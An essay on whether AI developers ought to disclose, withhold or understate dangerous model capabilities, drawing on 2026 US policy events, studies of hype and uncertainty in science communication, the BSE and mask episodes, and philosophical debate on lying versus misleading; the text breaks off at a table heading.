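In September 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked 47 experienced people working on AI risk whether it should fund better measurements of what language models can do. Of the 30 who replied, 25 thought this would be good or leaned that way, one leaned against it and four had no idea. The result suggests that Christiano's view was common among specialists. However, the foundation chose whom to ask and was a major funder of their field, the survey wasn't anonymous, and the official who ran it was married to Christiano.

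Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the four. He agreed that people probably need to see what AI can do, but he doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. He expected developers either to carry on regardless or to realise they were in deep trouble and slow down drastically. He also feared that tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on capabilities straight away.

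If Soares is right, disclosure is worth less than Christiano thought. Suppose that Christiano's estimate that the benefits are 5 to 10 times the harm assumes a competent response, and that the real chance of one is only a fifth. The benefits would then be 1 to 2 times the harm, and guesses this rough can't settle whether disclosure is worthwhile. But the better of Soares's two outcomes also requires people to realise that they are in trouble, and they are less likely to do so if developers have been telling them that the models are weak. His doubt therefore gives little support to understatement, though it is a reason to prepare a response before people hear the news.

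Events since then are a partial test of this argument. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order requiring developers to test their models for safety and share the results with the government. Companies kept announcing stronger models that year, and METR first published its graph in March, but the administration still firmly opposed restrictions in early 2026.

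The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more effect. That month OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the staff of a House committee on what their new models meant for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). On June 2 Trump signed an order on advanced AI, which R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) traces to the recent launches. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* and Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) both credit Mythos with the administration's change of mind. Rinehart quotes someone from the national security world as saying, "No one cared about AI until Mythos."

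The administration reversed a settled position on the same subject within weeks of the announcement, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But these writers credit the model, and a private briefing about it might have influenced the White House just as much. The episode is better evidence that governments react to dangerous capabilities than that they need a public announcement to do so.

The sponsors of the Frontier Act, a bill to make AI developers publish reports on their models and disclose serious incidents, had already drafted a version of it before news broke of a hacking incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hashim, in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, notes that the bill they introduced that week had a new name and new provisions, which implies an earlier version. The news gave them a better argument for the bill,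 and one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, called the incident a preview of the catastrophic risk from AI. The incident's effect on the Senate is easier to trace, because on September 30, 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave senators written testimony about it.

These responses don't yet amount to the plan that Soares found missing. Under a voluntary arrangement, the US government now wants to examine the most advanced models for 30 days before their release. If officials find something alarming, they will still have to decide what to do, and a developer that disagrees can stop cooperating.

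## What hype, hedging and false reassurance do to public trust

Officials and the public can prepare for a new capability only if they believe the people who report it. A developer may lose their trust by exaggerating or by giving reassurance that turns out to be false. It may also fear that admitting uncertainty will make it look incompetent. Researchers have studied these effects mostly in health news, official statistics and climate science, where the record is longer than for AI.

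### Where exaggerated health news comes from

Scientists often blame journalists for hype. To find out where it starts, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted three things as exaggeration: advice more direct than the paper's, claims of cause based only on a correlation, and claims about people based on studies of animals, cells or simulations. For example, if a paper finds only that people who drink more wine have more cancer, the claim that wine causes cancer is an exaggeration, because something else, such as smoking, might explain the link.

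| | Advice | Claims of cause | Claims about people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press releases that exaggerated | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News stories that exaggerated, if the release did | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News stories that exaggerated, if the release did not | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Exaggerated releases that made the news | 59% | 57% | 50% |
| Other releases that made the news | 52% | 50% | 43% |

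On these figures, roughly 70% or more of the exaggerated stories of each kind followed a press release that was already exaggerated. The true amount of exaggeration was probably higher, because the researchers measured it against the papers, which can exaggerate too.

Press officers presumably exaggerate to get coverage, but it may not work. Exaggerated releases made the news seven percentage points more often in each category, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a gain of more than 20 points. Because exaggeration wasn't assigned at random, the comparison can't show how much coverage the same study would have got from a more sober release.

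Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern in press releases from prominent journals in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) replicated the 2014 study using British university research from 2014 and 2015. The link between exaggeration in press releases and in news held for causal claims and claims about people, but not for advice. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), Bratton, Adams and colleagues found that unwarranted causal claims in press releases became less common after the 2014 study came out. Bad publicity may have helped, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it.

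### A trial of more careful press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that tested the effect on coverage. Nine British press offices sent the researchers health press releases shortly before issuing them, and the researchers randomly chose which of 312 would get suggested changes.

One suggested change to the press releases matched the headline and main claims to the evidence. The wording would be that wine "may" increase the risk of cancer if the study found a correlation, but could drop the "may" if the study was an experiment. The other change added a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause. Some releases got both changes, and a control group got only a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could refuse the suggestions, and they accepted about three in five of each kind.

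Journalists covered 55% of the releases whose claims the researchers had tried to match to the evidence, and 55% of the rest. For the added sentence, the figures were 53% and 56%. Given the margins of error, the first change could have reduced coverage by up to about nine percentage points and the second by up to about six.

The comparison is limited because many of the control releases were already cautious. Journalists in the different groups read fairly similar material, so the share of news headlines that matched the evidence rose only from 52% to 56%. Adams and colleagues therefore also sorted the releases by their actual wording. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did and 32% when it didn't. Of the releases that explained what the study could establish, 66% made the news, compared with 52% of the others. But this sorting wasn't random, and the studies with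 careful releases may have been more newsworthy to begin with.

Neither analysis provides much evidence that accuracy reduces news coverage, so the fear of being ignored is a poor excuse for hype. If caveats don't put journalists off, a developer that wants to avoid attention is also unlikely to keep a striking test score out of the news through careful wording alone.

### Hype in AI research

AI researchers' writing has become more sensational. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counted sensational words, such as those that stress a result's novelty or importance, in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, while abstracts outside machine learning changed more slowly. The gap widened faster after late 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely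 available, which fits the paper's suggestion that these assistants add hype.

Counting words doesn't show whether a result deserved the praise, and AI improved enormously over those years. Promotional language isn't confined to AI either. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) describes an earlier study that tracked 139 promotional adjectives in about 2.4 million abstracts from biomedical research funded by the US government. The study found that their use grew significantly between 1985 and 2020.

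Hype about AI can also come from ordinary words with a second, technical meaning. When a developer says that a model "understands" a question, most readers imagine something like a human mind, but the developer can fall back on a narrower definition if anyone objects. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) calls this "glosslighting" and argues that it works because people already have strong ideas about intelligence and social life. The essay is also critical of warnings. It groups the suggestion that AI could threaten humanity's existence with the belief that a company's system was becoming sentient, as claims that liken AI to humans and that researchers may or may not sincerely believe.

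A developer that reports a dangerous capability can therefore expect some readers to take the report as advertising, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But this argument is philosophical, and neither it nor the word counts measure how many readers react that way.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A developer that wants to avoid hype has to say how sure it is of its results. Many scientists and officials worry that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

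In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a central figure, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Some also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", while others read only that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives each group's average trust on a seven-point scale.

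| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range caused no statistically significant loss of trust, but the vague statement lowered trust in the number by one point. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, a range did lower trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough to keep people from taking the admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

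Some of the loss of trust was reasonable, because someone who had assumed the unemployment figure was exact should rely on it a little less after learning that it isn't. The bigger problem is that readers can't tell from the vague statement how much less to rely on the figure. Readers can also miss small changes in wording. People who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure was no more uncertain than people who read "116,000" did.

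The pattern held in the fourth experiment, where people read about a political topic, migration from the European Union. Those with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less than others did, but the two groups reacted to statements of uncertainty in much the same way.

The BBC then let the researchers vary a live article on its news website. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. People who volunteer for a survey on the BBC's website may be unusually trusting. But *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for COVID-19 statistics,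 from an experiment with 10,519 people. A range lowered trust in the number slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in the source.

Older research was less encouraging. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews a study of environmental health risks in which about a third of people thought that discussing a range made the government look less competent, and about 40% doubted that it was telling the truth. The difference may be due to the topic, because people who hear that a chemical near their home might be harmless or dangerous have more at stake than people reading about unemployment. News about a dangerous AI system is probably more like news about the chemical.

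Still, these experiments give a developer little reason to hide its margin of error. Giving a numerical range, the form METR used in its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, reduced trust only a little, while expressing uncertainty in words alone, such as "The model may be somewhat better than our tests suggest", reduced it the most.

### Why climate scientists may have predicted too little

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argued that climate scientists underestimate change more often than they overestimate it, although critics often accuse them of alarmism. The paper reviewed studies that compared past projections with later measurements and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes, particularly in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Between 1993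 and 2006, for example, satellites measured the sea rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year, while the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 had been less than 2.

Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggest that it comes from the scientific norms of restraint, objectivity, scepticism, rationality, dispassion and moderation. A dramatic conclusion can make a scientist look emotional, so scientists may demand more evidence for it than for a mild one. If enough of them do this, most of their mistakes will be understatements, even though none of them intends to mislead.

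The climate scientist James Hansen had made a similar complaint in 2007 about researchers who study ice sheets. That year the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. The report explained the omission, but anyone who saw only the numbers could easily mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case.

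RealClimate (2019), a blog written by climate scientists, replied that such examples show a preference for what scientists can calculate over what they can only describe, not a fear of drama. Another example was a 1992 warning that severe ozone loss might occur over the Arctic. The forecast depended on the weather staying cold, and the loss didn't happen. RealClimate took this as a lesson in stating a forecast's conditions. The warning is an odd example of scientists being too cautious, although the criticism that followed may have made them more cautious later.

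The thesis also fits some quantities better than others. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. If the norms of science pushed every forecast down, we would expect temperature projections to have been too low as well.

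Most of the scientists whom Brysse and colleagues describe believed their published figures, so they were not understating anything in the strict sense. A scientist who privately expected much faster melting, but published a low figure because it was easier to defend, would be closer to understatement. Others defend reticence as a way to avoid raising false alarms and losing credibility. In *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015) answered that both sides overlook that a habit of caution can change the conclusions scientists reach as well as the way they express them.

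### Britain's reassurance about beef

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". Nobody knew whether people could catch it. In February 1989 a government working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood reported that human infection was most unlikely, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Later that year the government banned the cattle parts most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food.

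In May 1990 a cat died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE might cross between species. Some schools stopped serving beef. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely. Ministers and officials kept reassuring the public for almost six years. In December 1995 the prime minister, John Major, told Parliament that there was no scientific evidence that people could catch BSE or that eating beef caused Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal human brain disease.

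On March 20, 1996, the health secretary announced that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of CJD in unusually young people. The most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

A committee under a senior judge, Lord Phillips, investigated the government's response up to that day. The BSE Inquiry (2000) concluded that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk to people was remote. But officials' fear of causing an irrational scare had shaped what they told the public. The inquiry judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and people felt betrayed when the truth came out.

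Ministers implied more certainty than they had, but they didn't understate the risk by the definition used for AI capabilities, since they thought it was very low. Southwood's group had based its judgement on thin evidence and warned what would follow if it was wrong. As officials repeated the judgement over the years, they dropped the warning and treated the judgement as established fact.

The reassurance also weakened the precautions. As far as anyone knew, beef was safe only if slaughterhouses removed the banned parts. The inquiry found that the government had not properly explained the possible risk to the people who removed them or enforced the rule. Workers who kept hearing that BSE was no danger to people had little reason to be thorough, and in 1995 inspectors were still finding pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses that had already passed inspection.

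Several surveys followed the announcement, but none of them measures the damage well:

- Smith, Young and Gibson (1999), in *How now, mad-cow?*, were already surveying meat consumers in central Scotland when the news broke. They traced a total of 50 people from their original sample, questioned them again within three days, and concluded that the scare had reduced trust in sources of information. The timing was excellent, but the follow-up group was small and the researchers couldn't tell how long the effect would last.
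- In a 1998 survey in Northern Ireland, published by the research centre ARK, 30% of people said that of six possible sources they would have least confidence in a government scientist talking about BSE. Only 2% chose a university scientist. Newspaper journalists did worse still, at 37%.
- Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999) reported a poll for the Cabinet Office in which most people did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety. Yet 86% had confidence in the food they ate.

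The last two polls have no earlier figures for comparison, and the Cabinet Office poll also covered genetically modified food, which was itself controversial. The contrast between government and university scientists is harder to dismiss, since both would have been describing the same disease. It suggests that people had lost faith in the government more than in science.

Britain had meanwhile set up an independent Food Standards Agency. When the inquiry reported, the agency's chairman, John Krebs, blamed "secrecy, and the reluctance to trust the public", according to Just Food, and promised that the agency would never again withhold vital information about food risks. By 2004 a survey had found that trust in food quality was generally highest in Britain, and The Poultry Site's *UK - the Most Trusting Food Consumers* (2004) attributed this largely to the response to scares such as BSE. Trust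 in food isn't the same as trust in ministers, but the recovery suggests that trust can return if an institution changes how it behaves.

### The advice against masks

In early 2020, as COVID-19 spread, hospitals around the world were running short of masks. On February 29 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying them. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus", but that patients and communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. On March 8 Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said in a television interview that there was no reason for people to walk around in masks. He also mentioned the risk of a shortage.

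Many readers wondered why nurses needed masks if masks didn't work. Nurses spend hours close to infected patients and know how to fit a mask properly, which could explain the difference. But the message put a claim about effectiveness next to a request to save supplies, so people had reason to suspect that the need to save supplies had influenced the claim.

The evidence at the time was weak. Trials of masks against flu in homes and student residences had given mixed results, often because too few people wore them. The trials hadn't shown a clear benefit, but they hadn't ruled one out, and "not effective" suggested that they had. Researchers were also learning that people without symptoms could spread the new virus, which gave apparently healthy people more reason to cover their faces. On April 3 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, recommended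 that the public wear cloth coverings, which would leave medical masks for hospitals.

In June 2020 Fauci explained that health officials had been worried about shortages, and critics took this as an admission that the earlier advice had been a lie. A private email he sent on February 5, 2020, which became public in 2021, is evidence against that reading. In it he told a former health secretary, who had asked about a trip, that shop-bought masks did little to keep the virus out and were really for people who were already infected. Fauci seems to have believed the advice when he gave it, though it is harder to know whether every official did.

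Trust did fall over the following months. In polls by KFF, an American health research organisation, the share of people with at least a fair amount of trust in the CDC's information on the virus dropped from 83% in April 2020 to 67% in September. Trust in Fauci fell from 78% to 68%.

The change in mask advice doesn't explain all of this. Among Republicans, trust in Fauci fell from 77% to 48%, but among Democrats it rose from 80% to 86%. Both groups had heard the same change in advice, so the split probably owes more to President Trump's public disagreements with Fauci. The April poll also came after most of the early statements about masks, so it missed any immediate loss of trust they caused. Most people still followed the new advice after the reversal. The Pew Research Center found that 65% of American adults were regularly wearing masks in shops by early June, and 85% by August.

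The mask episode is therefore weaker evidence than BSE that false reassurance destroys trust, but it better shows how a second motive makes a statement hard to interpret. Officials could have said, "We don't know how much masks help the public, and hospitals need them more." They would have been asking for the same sacrifice without giving critics a claim to disprove.

### How far the findings apply to AI

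None of these studies tested how rivals react, so they provide little evidence about whether a quiet announcement slows a race. BBC readers were judging a figure that they couldn't check and weren't competing with, whereas an AI company's engineers can test a competitor's released model and compare its results with their own. The experiments also measured the public's trust just after people had read one short text. People hear from AI developers regularly and can try many of the models themselves, so their trust may depend more on whether earlier claims held up.

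The trial of press releases also does not support understatement. Adams and colleagues softened claims only where the evidence was weak. When a study was an experiment, they kept or restored the plain statement of cause. Nobody tested the equivalent of reporting 60% for a model that scores 82%, which would have been to write "may" about a result that a good experiment had established. Sam Altman's request that followers expect less of OpenAI was much closer to what the trial did, because he was responding to a false rumour.

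BSE is a closer parallel to understatement, but the British ministers who lost the public's trust believed what they were saying. A developer that understates a capability knows its account is wrong, so people would probably be angrier if they found out. They might well find out, because users can test a released model, employees change jobs, and internal messages come out in court. But few people care about a programming score as much as they care about what they fed their children, so their anger would probably depend on whether the hidden capability had hurt anyone.

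The failure in the slaughterhouses may carry over more directly, because it doesn't depend on anyone discovering a deception. People put less effort into a precaution when they hear there is no danger. If a developer says its model is poor at finding software flaws, a bank's security staff have less reason to fix flaws quickly. Like the slaughterhouse workers, they could act sensibly on the information they had and still leave the danger in place.

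A developer worried about rivals could state its second motive openly, an option American health officials passed up. It could say, "We are not publishing this score because we don't want to speed up our competitors." But unlike the request to save masks for hospitals, this explanation would also alert the competitors.

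## Whether understatement wrongs the people it misleads

Suppose a developer reports a score of 60% for a model that scored 82%, its rivals relax, and nobody finds out. The developer has slowed the race without losing anyone's trust. But a bank that put off fixing its software because of the low score may still have a complaint, even if nobody broke in. The developer chose, without asking, what the bank would believe about its own safety. Whether the complaint is fair is a moral question, which forecasts of rivals' reactions can't settle.

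### Is misleading better than lying?

Some moralists have held that all lying is wrong, but none has said so of all deception, according to *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*. A developer that says "over 60%" when the score is 82% might hope to be judged more leniently because its statement is misleading but true.

In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to them, if everything else is equal. Saul discusses a dying woman who asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday but knows that he has since been killed. "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true. With either answer, the doctor would be trying to make her believe that her son is alive. In Webber's (2023) summary of Saul's reasoning, lying and misleading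 need not differ in intention, in outcome, or even significantly in the means.

Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, argued against Saul that lying does a different kind of damage to the speaker's credibility. People who catch a developer misleading them with "over 60%" learn not to trust what it implies, but they can still trust what it literally states. If they catch it lying with "60%", they can't trust either. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, adds that words keep their meanings because speakers follow a convention of truthfulness. A misleader follows this convention, but a liar benefits from it while breaking it, which is unfair to everyone else. *Better lie* argues instead that misleading is usually worse, because a liar needs people only to accept the words, while a misleader also exploits their willingness to work out what the speaker meant.

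These differences matter less for test results than in conversation. Readers of a technical report have to trust what it implies, for example that the developer gave the model the usual tools and didn't pick its worst run. If they could trust only the literal words, they would learn very little from "over 60%", which is true of every score above 60%. The bank can't cross-examine the developer or rerun a test on a model it has no access to, so the developer can't use the excuse sometimes made for misleading statements, that a careful listener could have asked another question. Pointing out that "over 60%" was literally true therefore does little to answer the bank's complaint.

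If a developer withholds a score, the bank can at least ask, hire a tester, or take precautions just in case, but a falsely low score gives the bank a reason to stop investigating.

### Defending a deception to the people it deceives

In *Lying*, Sissela Bok (1999) proposes that people test whether a deception is justified by asking whether they could defend it publicly to reasonable people, including those they would deceive. This guards against bias, because liars tend to find their own reasons convincing. WWURA's *Lying*, a review of the book, describes Bok's view that deceit takes away people's power to make informed choices. Bok also notices that liars don't want others to lie to them, and a developer that understates its own scores would likewise want accurate ones from its competitors.

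The defence has to justify the general practice, but it doesn't require revealing each deception as it happens. Drivers can agree that the police should use some unmarked cars, even though they won't recognise one when it follows them. But if a developer announced, "We sometimes report lower scores than our models achieve, when the true ones might speed up a competitor," a bank would have little reason to agree unless it had another way to learn the truth. The announcement would also defeat the practice, because readers would take "60%" to mean "60% or more" and learn hardly more than if the developer had reported no score.

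A developer could, however, announce that it doesn't publish scores on certain tests of dangerous capabilities and then keep those scores secret for years. Withholding can therefore pass Bok's test, which understatement almost certainly fails.

### The argument for a duty to disclose

A developer that withholds results openly may still wrong people if it owed them the information. The argument that it does has three premises:

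1. People exposed to a serious risk have a claim to the information they need to protect themselves, or to decide whether to accept the risk.
2. Some AI capabilities create such a risk, and at first only the developer knows about them.
3. The developer can share this information without sacrificing anything more important.

If all three are true, the developer wrongs people by staying silent. Falsely claiming that its AI's capabilities are low wrongs them further, because the developer also uses their trust to stop them from protecting themselves.

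The first premise has become familiar in medicine. *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) cites a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some doctors said they feared patients would kill themselves, although they had no good evidence for this. Patients who didn't know they had cancer couldn't make a real choice about treatment or how to spend the time they had left.

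People can have a right to know about a danger without having a right to know how to create it, which partly answers the objection that information about a risk can itself be dangerous. The bank needs to know which software to fix and how quickly, but it doesn't need instructions for the attack. The objection is stronger when the warning alone would show attackers where to look, or when nobody could use the information for protection, as with Fermi's measurement of carbon. Consent is also difficult when a risk affects everyone. No individual can opt out of a pandemic started with a model's help, so governments have to decide for their citizens whether to accept that risk. The premise therefore supports telling the people who can act on the information, who may be a few officials.

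The second premise may overstate what the developer knows. An alarming result could come from a faulty test, and a false alarm can do harm. But a developer that waits for certainty is making a decision on other people's behalf. Suppose a break-in would cost a hospital $20 million, and closing the gap in its software would cost $1 million. Closing it is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 5%. A developer that keeps quiet until it is 95% sure is applying its own standard of proof to the hospital's problem. It could instead report the result along with its doubts, and the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that giving a numerical range does little to reduce trust.

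One objection to the third premise is that managers look after shareholders' money, and a disclosure that helps rivals could cost shareholders a great deal. But shareholders can't authorise managers to do something that would be wrong for the shareholders to do themselves. A sole owner who knew that the company's model could break into hospitals would be wrong to refuse to warn them just because the warning would lower the company's value. Shareholders have a fair claim to keep the method secret, since nobody needs it for protection. They also have little reason to welcome understatement, even apart from what the law says, because anyone who sells shares after reading a falsely low score may sell too cheaply.

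A developer could also object that disclosure would speed up the race and so endanger the people who have a claim to the information. If the developer is right, the third premise fails. But the developer would then be judging that the hospital is safer not knowing, much as the doctors in 1961 judged that their patients were better off not knowing.

### The computing profession's rule

The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, says that computing professionals should fully disclose "all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems" to "the appropriate parties" (ACM, 2018). The same clause prohibits deliberately misleading claims as well as false ones, so the claim "over 60%" would break it too. Another clause calls for extraordinary care with machine learning systems and requires professionals to report anything that might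 result in major risk. The code also warns that careless reporting of risks can do harm.

ACM doesn't define the "appropriate parties". They could be a regulator or a customer, so a member may be able to follow the rule without telling the public. The code applies to ACM's members as individuals, and its main sanction is against their membership. A member who writes a report with a false score can therefore break the code, but the company that publishes the report can't.

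The code also covers employees who want to report an understatement. Members should protect trade secrets unless a secret is evidence that someone has broken the law or the code itself, in which case they may disclose it to the appropriate authorities. Since a deliberately misleading claim breaks the code, an internal test score that proved the public score false would seem to fall under this exception.

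### How much a developer must volunteer

A broader view is that people should say what they believe about grave matters even when nobody asks. Connor Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all progress towards AGI to stop, accused other people worried about AI of failing to do this. They said many people they had spoken to also wanted it to stop but publicly promoted milder policies, such as letting developers build larger models if their safety measures kept up. These people thought officials would take them more seriously if they sounded moderate.

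Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because the speakers were hiding their beliefs in ways that predictably misled others. They thought it also made anyone who openly called for a halt look like a crank. If everyone who privately agreed said so, there might be enough of them to act together. Leahy and Gabe accepted that honest people would lose influence at first, but thought people should be honest even if they believed it made disaster more likely.

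The argument about isolation also applies to capabilities. If several developers have alarming results but each describes its models' capabilities as modest, an engineer who raises concerns at one of them will look eccentric, and officials may see no reason to investigate the others.

Commenters objected that the definition of lying was far too broad. One gave the example of taking iron supplements once a week and not mentioning it in brief conversations. People will predictably assume the commenter doesn't take them, but the commenter hasn't lied to them. Another pointed out that someone can campaign for cuts in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better still. This commenter also doubted that the accused held the belief they were supposedly hiding, since many of them thought that policies short of a pause could greatly reduce the risk.

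A third commenter, who had spoken to people working on AI policy, was more sympathetic to the complaint. The commenter thought many of them argued for regulation by warning about biological weapons, although they were more worried about AI systems taking over. They did believe in the danger they described, so the commenter called this omission rather than lying, but still found it troubling that officials weren't hearing their advisers' main concern.

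This commenter drew the line at direct questions, saying it would be a lie to answer one in a way that implied a lower risk than the speaker believed in. In reply, someone cited a Senate hearing where a senator asked Jason Matheny, an influential figure in AI policy, how much risk AGI posed. Matheny said "I don't know" and then recommended precautions. The person who cited the hearing thought this didn't reflect Matheny's real views, while another commenter thought calling it a lie went too far. Someone who is very worried can truthfully say "I don't know" if they are also very uncertain, so outsiders can't tell from the transcript whether Matheny's answer was honest.

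Drawing the line at direct questions would let a developer keep many results to itself, as long as nobody needs them for protection. Preparing an honest answer in advance would also help. A developer that always says "We don't discuss unreleased models" reveals nothing by repeating it when it has something to hide.

### Lying to the murderer at the door

Someone without a prepared answer may give the secret away by refusing to speak. In a 1797 essay, Immanuel Kant discussed a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether your friend is in the house. Kant held that you must not lie, even to save your friend's life, and PhilPapers' *Lying vs misleading* gives this as an example of the view that lying is never allowed. Most people find his conclusion very hard to accept. Kant was replying to the writer Benjamin Constant, who thought that nobody has a right to a truth that would harm others.

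A developer that understates its results could use Constant's reply. If a rival would respond to the truth by dropping its safety tests and endangering everyone, perhaps it has no right to the truth either. That would justify deceiving the rival even if everyone else deserved honesty.

But few rivals are like the murderer, who means to kill. A rival means to build a product and probably thinks its own precautions are adequate. OpenAI hurried to solve Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour, and says it kept its usual safeguards. A developer is also a poor judge of whether a rival is reckless, because the two compete for customers. The rival could make the same accusation in return, and each would then have permission to deceive the other. The developer also has more time to decide than the person answering the murderer, who must reply at once.

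### Acts that are right only in secret

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have rejected Bok's demand for a public defence. He was a utilitarian, who thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he reasoned that some acts do good if they stay secret but do harm if other people hear of them and copy them. It could then be right to do such an act secretly but wrong to recommend it openly, and he thought this doctrine should itself be kept fairly secret.

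On this view, a single false score that calmed a dangerous rival could be right, even though scores would become worthless if every developer did the same. A utilitarian can't easily dismiss this reasoning. Its weakness is that it relies on the developer to judge how the rival will react, how likely the truth is to leak, and how much harm will come to people who rely on the score. The developer has money at stake in those judgements, and secrecy prevents anyone else from correcting them. Several developers could each conclude that their case was an exception, and public scores would then become worthless even though nobody had recommended that outcome.

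### John's case against sincerity

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argued that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. His main example was climate science. In *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023), Figdor explains John's reasoning and then criticises it.

In John's account, people learn from a scientific body by assuming that its claims meet scientific standards and that claims which meet those standards deserve belief. The speaker's private opinion doesn't matter. An IPCC spokesperson may report a consensus they personally doubt, but should not announce a personal belief that nobody has reviewed.

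John argues against transparency on the grounds that many people have an idealised picture of science and may reject sound findings if they see how scientists really work. For example, when emails between climate scientists became public in 2009, some looked like evidence of sharp practice, although Moore says they showed nothing particularly unusual.

John also thinks that scientists may sometimes say something false to get people to accept an important truth. He imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the sheep but shouts that there is a pack, because the townsfolk won't come otherwise. The shepherd has "well-led" them, since they now correctly believe that the sheep are in danger.

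John's point about sincerity could help a developer whose testing is incomplete. Suppose the developer has confirmed a score of 60%, but its staff privately expect 82% once they finish. It may report only the 60%, as long as it says that testing is continuing and the score may rise.

Once the developer has confirmed 82%, John's argument counts against it. He proposes replacing the norm of honesty with a rule against "wishful speaking", or making poorly established claims for their practical effects. Publishing a score of 60% to calm a rival clearly breaks that rule. The shepherd's lie doesn't justify the false score either, because the lie gives the townsfolk a true belief about the danger, while the score gives the bank a false one, as if the shepherd had seen a pack of wolves and reported a stray dog.

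Figdor objects that even the original shepherd manipulates the townsfolk, which is John's own objection to wishful speaking. Kelsall also rejects John's position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*. Moore adds that well-leading works only if the audience already trusts the speaker and doesn't know what the speaker is doing. Many people are already suspicious of AI companies, so a developer that tried it would be taking a large risk.

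Moore also questions the assumption that experts have nothing to learn from outsiders. AIDS activists challenged how researchers ran clinical trials, and Moore thinks exchanges like this can produce better science. After Anthropic shared its reasoning about automated AI research, METR found gaps in it. Outsiders can't help a developer in this way if they have only a false score.

### One sentence, two audiences

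Only the murderer at the door hears the lie told to him, but a developer's public statement reaches everyone. Suppose a developer learns on Monday that its new model can break into the software that controls power stations. On Wednesday it will publish one sentence about the model, which a reckless rival and a regulator will both read. If the rival learns what the model can do, it will drop two months of safety testing to catch up. On Friday the regulator will decide whether to issue an emergency rule that makes power companies disconnect the software from the internet.

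| What the developer publishes | What the rival does | What the regulator does |
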